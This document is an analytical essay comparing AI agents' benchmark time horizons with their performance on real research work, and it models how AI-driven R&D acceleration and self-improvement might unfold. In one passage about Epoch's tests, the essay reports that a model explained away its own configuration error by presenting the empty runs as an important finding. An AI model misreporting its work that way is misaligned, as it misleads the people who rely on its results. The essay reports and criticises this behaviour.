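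OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human hours, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks and uses programs to score the results. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, such a chart shows 50%, while the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes are presumably most common in work that needs judgement, so the chart would underrepresent such work.

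"Unaided" is a demanding standard too. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Some of those agents would probably have recovered if left alone. Nobody can intervene in a METR task, so an agent that goes off course and then recovers still passes. At OpenAI, a researcher may step in before the same agent recovers, and its success then doesn't count as unaided.

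OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose that in March researchers delegate only easy tasks, and agents finish half of them. By October agents finish 70% of the easy tasks, so researchers start delegating an equal number of hard ones, of which agents finish 30%. The overall rate is still 50%, although the agents have improved. If researchers instead learn which tasks agents can't do and stop delegating them, the rate rises even if the agents haven't improved.

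### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its regular work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It scored the results by the standard it applies to its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand a task over to a model only if it met every requirement, and it would have rejected or revised everything the models submitted.

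The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement or learning a style from examples. Astra, for instance, ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs returned nothing, which Astra reported as an important finding about the models' abilities. Setting the limit too low was an ordinary mistake, but explaining away the evidence of it was worse. In the graphics task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

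A model can score 65% and still rarely complete a whole task, so the score does not measure how close the task is to automation. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 65% of the time would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 95% each, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore take many tasks past Epoch's standard fairly quickly, unless the requirements that models already meet are the easy ones, as Hong and colleagues suspect.

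Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work and has removed it from the test. Removing it is sensible for Epoch but makes progress harder to track. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that agents can do, the remaining ones will always make agents look unready.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer round with those two models and four others. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, although two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

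### Simulated offices and professional work

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which agents work through a nine-hour office day. Their responsibilities change during the day, and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

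That is a far wider spread than on the ECI, where the leading models are only a few points apart. All-or-nothing scoring may explain much of it, because it can turn a modest difference in reliability into a large difference in scores. If a day consisted of ten independent duties, a model that handled each correctly 96% of the time would complete about two-thirds of its days, while one that handled each correctly 85% of the time would complete about a fifth. A simulated office still gives clearer feedback than a real one, because a program or a fixed set of rules has to determine whether the day went well.

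In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners in fields such as chip design, law, biology and trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they rate it as bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate, so the results are little evidence of how models would perform in the average office.

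### Naam's case against the extrapolations

Naam argues that data from inside companies refutes the best-known forecasts. The ECI-based estimate for the best model in September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam takes Google's data from its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. The original AI 2027 scenario is only slightly closer, with ratios of 111 and 114.

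He also argues that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either forecast implied. He attributes this to benchmarks needing tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, which favors tidy problems and leaves out the messiness of real work, even in computing. If he is right, the bend of 2024 and the steady growth since then mostly reflect how agents perform on tests rather than on real work.

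The two bands in the table give an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes his ratio implies. His reading of OpenAI's data is therefore plausible, but it is harder to say what the comparison means.

### How much of the gap is real?

Much of the 133-fold gap comes from the forecast and the choice of model. When Naam matches the forecast to the models each company used, instead of the best model available, the ratios fall by a factor of about four, to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

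The conversion from the ECI is also doubtful. The index combines maths, software and much else, while METR's tasks are mostly software. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scores lower on software engineering than on maths, so its overall score probably overstates the length of software task it can finish. METR's own result for Astra is a horizon of about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, and the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of that, as for earlier models, the 80% horizon is 4 to 10 hours. This is well below 26.7 hours, which defeats the most dramatic version of Naam's claim, but it is still 20 to 50 times OpenAI's internal 12 minutes.

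Another objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, which would reduce an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour on possible tasks. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, whatever their length, it must succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. By METR's formula, it can do that only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls to 2 hours 48 minutes. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon of any length.

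Naam's choice of 80% therefore makes the gap especially sensitive to a few bad tasks. At 50%, the horizon is 40 hours on METR's suite, about 18 times the little over two hours at OpenAI. Impossible tasks could explain only a small part of that gap unless they were very common. A constant share of them would not explain the slow growth either, because if an agent became able to do tasks twice as long, its 50% and 80% horizons would both still double.

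Selection better explains the slow growth. As researchers delegate a wider mixture of work, some short tasks will be very hard for agents and some long ones easy, so success will depend less on length. The fitted slope in the table fell from 1.0 in March to 0.66 in October, which is why the 80% horizon barely changed while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. A real weakness in the agents could produce the same pattern, for instance if they had learned to finish many longer tasks but still failed unpredictably on some short ones. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving each new agent the same fixed sample of past tasks.

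Some of the gap may come from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR uses the time a newcomer to the project takes, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to researchers who already know the code. If newcomers take three times as long, OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes would be nearly 7 hours on METR's scale, and the gap would fall from a factor of 18 to 6.

The last reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam uses. Its agents would have to be about five doublings ahead to close a 33-fold gap, which is 18 months at the pace METR has recently measured. No comparison of released models suggests a lead that large. Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 level with GPT-6 Astra at the top of the ECI in October, and Fable 5.1 tied with Astra on Epoch's staff tasks.

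Anthropic may nonetheless be moving faster. In a late 2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025 but then rose faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic's unreleased models are harder to assess because it redacted parts of METR's study, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Naam fairly criticizes the company for not releasing internal data as detailed as OpenAI's. Until it does, the reply that Anthropic is moving faster is neither refuted nor well supported.

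After all these corrections, the real research tasks that agents can handle still appear to be several times shorter than their METR scores suggest, and perhaps more than ten times shorter. The claim that real ability is growing much more slowly has less support, because it rests on at most seven months of data and the 50% figures show rapid growth.

### Is judgement the missing component?

In several of these failures, the agent could do the technical work but misjudged what was worth doing or what a result meant. Mythos 5 chose the wrong measures of success, Astra mistook its own error for a discovery, and models designed evaluations that METR's staff could not use. If poor judgement is what holds back long projects, better judgement would make agents' existing skill at coding and analysis suddenly more useful.

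Other failures do not fit this explanation. The serving code at OpenAI had measurable results, and following Epoch's graphic style seems to be a matter of learning from examples. OpenAI's weak results in software engineering may also be partly specific to its models, since Lee and Kan et al. both find these models weaker there than elsewhere. "Judgement" may be several skills that need not improve together, such as choosing a goal, doubting a convenient result and knowing what a particular reader wants.

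The human interventions at OpenAI could help settle this. Judgement is the likely bottleneck if researchers mostly corrected the agent's aims or its reading of the results, but not if they mostly supplied passwords, restarted crashed programs or explained undocumented code. A direct experiment would be to give agents the same projects with and without a person who makes only the important choices, such as how to measure success and whether to trust a surprising result. If agents did much better with that little help, it would be stronger evidence of a missing component than any of the scores so far.

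### What the gap implies for thresholds

If judgement were the missing component and improved abruptly, real-work horizons could catch up with those METR measures. Closing the 18-fold gap at once would be a jump of about 4.2 doublings, equivalent to 21 months of progress at the five-month doubling time implied by OpenAI's figures. That would be larger than any jump on METR's chart, but far short of a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Without such a breakthrough, at that rate, agents would reach a horizon of one working week on OpenAI's research tasks in mid-2028.

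It is unknown whether progress on real work also sped up in 2024, as it did on checkable tasks. OpenAI's comparison begins in March 2026 and Epoch's tests began later still, so neither covers that period. Faster progress on checkable tasks may have sped up progress on real work too, or the gap between the two may have been widening for two years.

Usefulness thresholds depend much less on closing the gap, because an agent that fails often can still save time. Delegating saves time on average if instructions and checking take less time than the job takes by hand multiplied by the agent's chance of success. For a three-hour task, that limit is about 83 minutes at 46% success, 45 minutes at the 25% rate for serving code, and more than two hours and twenty minutes at the 79% rate for monitoring.

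This helps to explain why OpenAI's researchers use agents so heavily when the 80% horizon is only minutes long. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. Asked a hypothetical question in a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents. Poor judgement makes agents fail more often and makes their work harder to check, since it takes an expert to catch a confident misreading like Astra's. Work whose mistakes are easy to see will therefore tend to cross the threshold first, one kind of task at a time, as Epoch's charts did.

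Judgement may matter most for the feedback threshold. AI research includes a lot of coding and monitoring that agents can already take over, but it also requires choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

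## How fast capabilities could change after a threshold

The simplest forecast assumes that AI does not speed up its own development and that time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate. A horizon of 40 hours would have to double 2.1 times to reach a work-month (167 hours) and 5.6 times to reach a work-year (2,000 hours). The table starts from METR's November 2026 update.

| Horizon reached | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
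|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| Work-year | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |

The assumed doubling time affects the forecast dates more than the known measurement errors do. ErnestScribbler found that different assumptions changed doubling times by less than 10%, which moves the work-year date by two to four months. A systematic error in the human times could make today's horizon estimate wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move every date by four to eight months. Assuming a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 makes the work-year date 20 months later.

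These are also 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is now between 4 and 10 hours, then at the faster rate it will reach the same lengths 7 to 12 months later than the 50% horizon does. On the research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate, the 50% horizon was only a little over two hours in October and had been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would reach a work-month in mid-2029 and a work-year in late 2030. All these dates would come sooner if each doubling took less time than the last, as some forecasters expect.

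An agent that could finish a year-long project would be very different from today's agents, but on these assumptions, capabilities would reach that level without a sudden jump or a change in trend.

### Use can change faster than ability

Once agents pass a usefulness threshold, the amount of work people give them can grow much faster than their time horizon. For example, a company might have 1,000 jobs, of which 100 take a person up to four hours, 300 take four to eight hours, and the rest take longer. If it delegates every job no longer than the agent's 50% horizon, then doubling that horizon from four hours to eight quadruples the number of delegated jobs, from 100 to 400. The hours of work delegated rise even more, because the new jobs are longer.

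A company can also expand its use of agents just by spending more. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). At the recent pace measured by METR, time horizons would have grown about threefold in that time.

Anthropic reports a similar pattern in *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, although the time horizons METR measured grew about ninefold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The amount began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026 as agents began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.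 Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and not their quality.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that agents completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Agents' success rates had already been rising. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. For many kinds of job, delegating to an agent starts to save time somewhere between those two success rates.

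Revenue is a less reliable sign of such a change. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined revenue grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases.

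This kind of rise in use eventually stops, because a company can delegate at most all of its work. It could lead to lasting acceleration only if the work agents take over makes the next agents better.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from inside one company, Anthropic, where METR kept a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of their work. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

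METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence of a speed-up is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

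METR compared Anthropic's pace with an average over 19 months, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares it with the pace a year earlier. At 1.9 times that average, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it previously would have in nearly 23 months, which puts it about 11 months ahead of its old trend. The gain built up over the whole year rather than in a sudden jump.

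METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone, the figure the AI Futures Project uses. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. One of these could be a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that extra training compute may explain Claude Mythos Preview's unusual gain, in which case progress could slow again as compute returned to trend. Mowshowitz replies that a one-time jump fits the data only for public models, and that unreleased models show continuing acceleration.

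When METR included models from every developer, growth had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR did not determine whether the difference arose because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement of how much of the acceleration is due to AI, which is the part that matters most for feedback.

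Anthropic's public and private accounts differed slightly in emphasis. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That threshold is set by company policy, and crossing it does not mean that progress can sustain its own acceleration.

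### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

To double the pace of progress, researchers must work much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from METR's estimate how much faster researchers must have become. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has read only the public report, not the redacted evidence.

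Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements that make each unit of compute more effective. If AI has sped up only the software, the rate of software progress must have more than doubled for the overall rate to double. If software normally supplies half of all progress, its contribution has to rise from one half to one and a half, a threefold increase. If it supplies two-thirds, the increase is 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

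She then assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding software improvements:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, two to three times the improvement requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more of the labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

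A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days of thinking, typing and talking in one. This is more useful than having ten times as many employees, because they would get in one another's way.

The estimate of labour needed depends heavily on the assumed speed-up in overall progress. If software supplies half of progress and labour counts equally with compute, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for overall progress implies 2.6 to 25 times the labour, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The estimate also depends on the weight given to labour. Improving software 2.5 times as fast takes 6 times the labour if labour has an exponent of 0.5, 3.7 times at 0.7 and 21 times at 0.3. Any growth in Anthropic's compute beyond the old trend would reduce the labour needed.

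Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. But such reports have a poor record. In April 2026 the staff's average answer was fourfold, and Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everybody work four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about risk. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa calculated from the eightfold rise in code that individual researchers were probably more than twice as productive. One version of the calculation gave 2.3 to 2.7 times. Even this could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or mostly adds code that is barely useful.

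Anthropic's figure for supervised work in August provides another rough check. If agents had taken over 26% of the work and not affected the rest, researchers would have been 1.35 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, researchers would have had to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. Agents had probably taken over more by October, but a tenfold speed-up still seems high unless agents also greatly speed up the work that people direct closely. A speed-up of several times seems more plausible and would be enough under METR's lower estimates of progress.

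### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI progress accelerates by itself if each improvement raises research output by more than the next improvement grows harder. Chan and colleagues, who include Tom Davidson, a researcher known for his models of this process, write it as a growth equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour, counting both people and AI. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when labour increases, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, they assume that labour grows in proportion to software quality, since better software means more or better AI researchers on the same computers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to:

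A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β determines what happens next. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double training efficiency. The last row uses the average of the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, and the first row swaps the two exponents to show the opposite case.

| r | Time for each doubling | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate afterwards |
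|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 1.31 times the last | about 150 months | one-eleventh of today's |
| 1 | always 4.5 months | about 40 months | unchanged |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times the last | about 17 months | eleven times today's |

In the last case, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks by the end. The doublings would then keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them would fit into 19 months, so the equation must fail at some point. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it must, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and computers can run only so fast.

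The estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, who compared progress in three fields of AI with the number of people publishing in them. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one as low as 0.38. *GATE* (2025) cites an earlier figure of about 1.25 for software in fields such as computer vision and chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence as inconclusive on whether there could be runaway growth on fixed hardware, which it calls a "software-only singularity", using Davidson's term.

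These values may be too high. Researchers and computing power increased together, so the estimates may attribute to researchers some progress that came from bigger computers. The average λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate one another's work. But the values could also be too low, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also don't account for the possibility that one brilliant researcher, human or AI, can do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

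How quickly growth accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. If λ were 0.5, as in Cotra's calculation, and r were still 1.39, β would be 0.36. Each doubling would then take 91% as long as the last, and growth would take about 44 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. So even an r clearly above 1 does not guarantee an explosion within a year or two.

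Davidson has also made a simpler model. Lifland and colleagues report that it predicts superintelligence in around a year if a software-only singularity occurs. This estimate does not include the probability that the singularity will happen.

### How close the feedback is to the critical value

The equation above applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback while people are still involved. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

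return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better software on AI ability

They set the return to research at 1, because AI software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. From past data, they take the effect of better software on ability, measured on the ECI, to be about 6.5. For the feedback to sustain itself, each extra ECI point must then raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9%. Multiplying the three quantities gives about 0.6, below the 1 needed for the feedback to be self-sustaining.

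A product below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. With a product of about 0.6, an improvement worth one unit leads to a further 0.6, which leads to 0.36, and so on. If people and computing keep growing at their usual rates, the feedback multiplies the growth they cause by 1/(1 − product) in the long run. A product of 0.5 doubles growth, 0.585 (the unrounded estimate) makes it 2.4 times as fast, and 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. METR's estimate of doubled progress is therefore compatible with feedback well below the critical value of 1. Crossing a feedback threshold would also not look like a sudden change from outside, since progress would already be very fast just before it.

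*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement by how many equal improvements each round of improvement causes in the next, much as epidemiologists count how many new infections each infection causes. If the number is above 1, the process amplifies itself. The number can exceed 1 before anyone sees faster progress, because development cycles take time. Progress can also be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

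The 15% threshold is uncertain. If the return to research were 1.39 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 11%, not far above the 9% estimate. But OpenAI's 100-fold expansion of internal coding agents suggests research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it were growing fivefold a year and software efficiency were still tripling, the return would be 0.68 and the threshold about 22%. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect of AI on research has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

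### Forecasts before and after METR's assessment

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a forecast based on programmers' uplift from AI. Their main example used the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group. He thought that uplift was then 2, and that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months. He guessed that when uplift reached 20, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. On these estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in May 2028.

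Modest changes in the inputs change this date considerably. A doubling time of 3.5 months, close to what Anthropic's staff surveys imply, gives late 2027. A starting uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible figure, gives spring 2030. After considering other evidence, the three forecasters gave median dates of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues changed their minds within three months because of METR's assessment. Under their most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. On 10 November they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with this level of AI would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo had previously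 given even odds of reaching that level before 2029. The group now also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Rising uplift for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
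| Anthropic's share of automated work | late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it seems, because the methods all rely on Anthropic's internal data, METR's estimate or both. The full model also gives a later date if it has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. Another reason for caution is that when a model gives an observation a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. METR's range extends down to 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, the speed-up would be about 1.24. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

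Other forecasts are slower. In a February 2026 forecast in METR's *Notes*, Kwa used a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures model to estimate that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That forecast predates the assessment by nine months and concerns a demanding milestone. In August, Lifland still gave a 10% chance that AI able to replace programmers would not arrive until after October 2070. Naam rejects the 2027 forecasts because the tasks that agents finish inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter.

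The gap between 2027 and 2032 comes largely from two disagreements. One is whether AI has nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, which outsiders cannot check. The other is whether the feedback will keep strengthening once it meets limits that mattered less before.

### Limited computing for experiments

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and having more ideas does not give them more computers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens a day. That would be enough to run 20 million automated researchers if each used 500,000 tokens for a day's work, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. They would all have to share the same computers for experiments. OpenAI already used about 90% of its research computing for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite,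 so it had little left to divert to experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether clever thinking can replace experiments. If testing each idea takes a fixed amount of computing, ten times the labour produces no more tested ideas once all the computers are in use. If labour and computing count equally, ten times the labour produces about three times as many. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this question using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but its two models give conflicting answers. The available data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

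Experiments may not have to be large, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small ones, and AI could improve those predictions. More efficient algorithms alone would not solve a shortage of computing power for experiments, because they also make the largest training runs more efficient, and experiments would have to keep up with those runs. More computers would help. The supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and AI companies can spend rising revenue on them. But factories and data centres take years to build, so AI progress feeds back through hardware much more slowly than through software.

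### Time to train new models

A large training run can take three months or more. In the example with r at 1.39, the third doubling of software quality begins after about eight months and takes only 2.6 months. From then on, a model would be out of date before it finished training. Training time would therefore hardly affect the start of the acceleration but could severely slow the later part. When Lifland and colleagues added training time to their model in August, very fast acceleration became less likely.

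Companies can get around the delay of training a new model by continuing to improve an existing one after its main training, giving it better tools, or making it cheaper to run. These changes help researchers immediately. More efficient training also shortens the run needed to reach a given level of capability. Nobody knows how far such improvements can go without a new model, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how strongly training time would limit progress.

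### Harder ideas

Easy discoveries come first in most fields. In agriculture and semiconductors, it has taken more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. AI researchers have already found some of the easy improvements, such as removing duplicate pages from training text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that each such idea can be found only once.

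Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Similarly, if two parts of a training process each use half the computing and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most double the overall efficiency, even by reducing that part's computing to zero. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help unevenly like this and to cause "growth spurts", which would appear on a chart as a bend upwards followed by a bend back.

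The estimates of r already allow for ideas getting harder at the historical rate, and most of the central values are above 1. Rising difficulty therefore stops the acceleration only if r is lower than estimated or ideas get harder at a faster rate in future. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's summary, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Work that needs judgement

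If people have to do 10% of research themselves and AI does the rest instantly, research can become at most ten times as fast. If they have to do 20%, the limit is five times as fast. A small amount of work that needs human judgement could therefore limit how much research speeds up, however good agents become at writing code.

The limit rises as AI takes over more of this work. If the human share halves every six months, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the maximum speed-up doubles each time, from 10x to 20x and then 40x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a similar result, in which research capacity can grow only as fast as the slower of two processes: the growth in computing that better software makes available, and the shrinking of the human-only share. An explosion requires the human share to keep shrinking quickly, though AI does not have to take over everything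 at once.

Evidence is mixed on how quickly the gap between AI and human researchers is shrinking. In some situations, AI models have been more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, and Claude's success on Anthropic's least specified coding tasks rose fast. But METR's researchers found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra fails some research debugging problems that experienced people at OpenAI can solve.

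In another July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham conclude that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possible intermediate outcome, in which AI becomes good enough at optimising algorithms to keep speeding up that work but improves much more slowly at work that is harder to check. Progress in coding, maths and AI efficiency might then cross a feedback threshold years before agents could run most long projects on their own.
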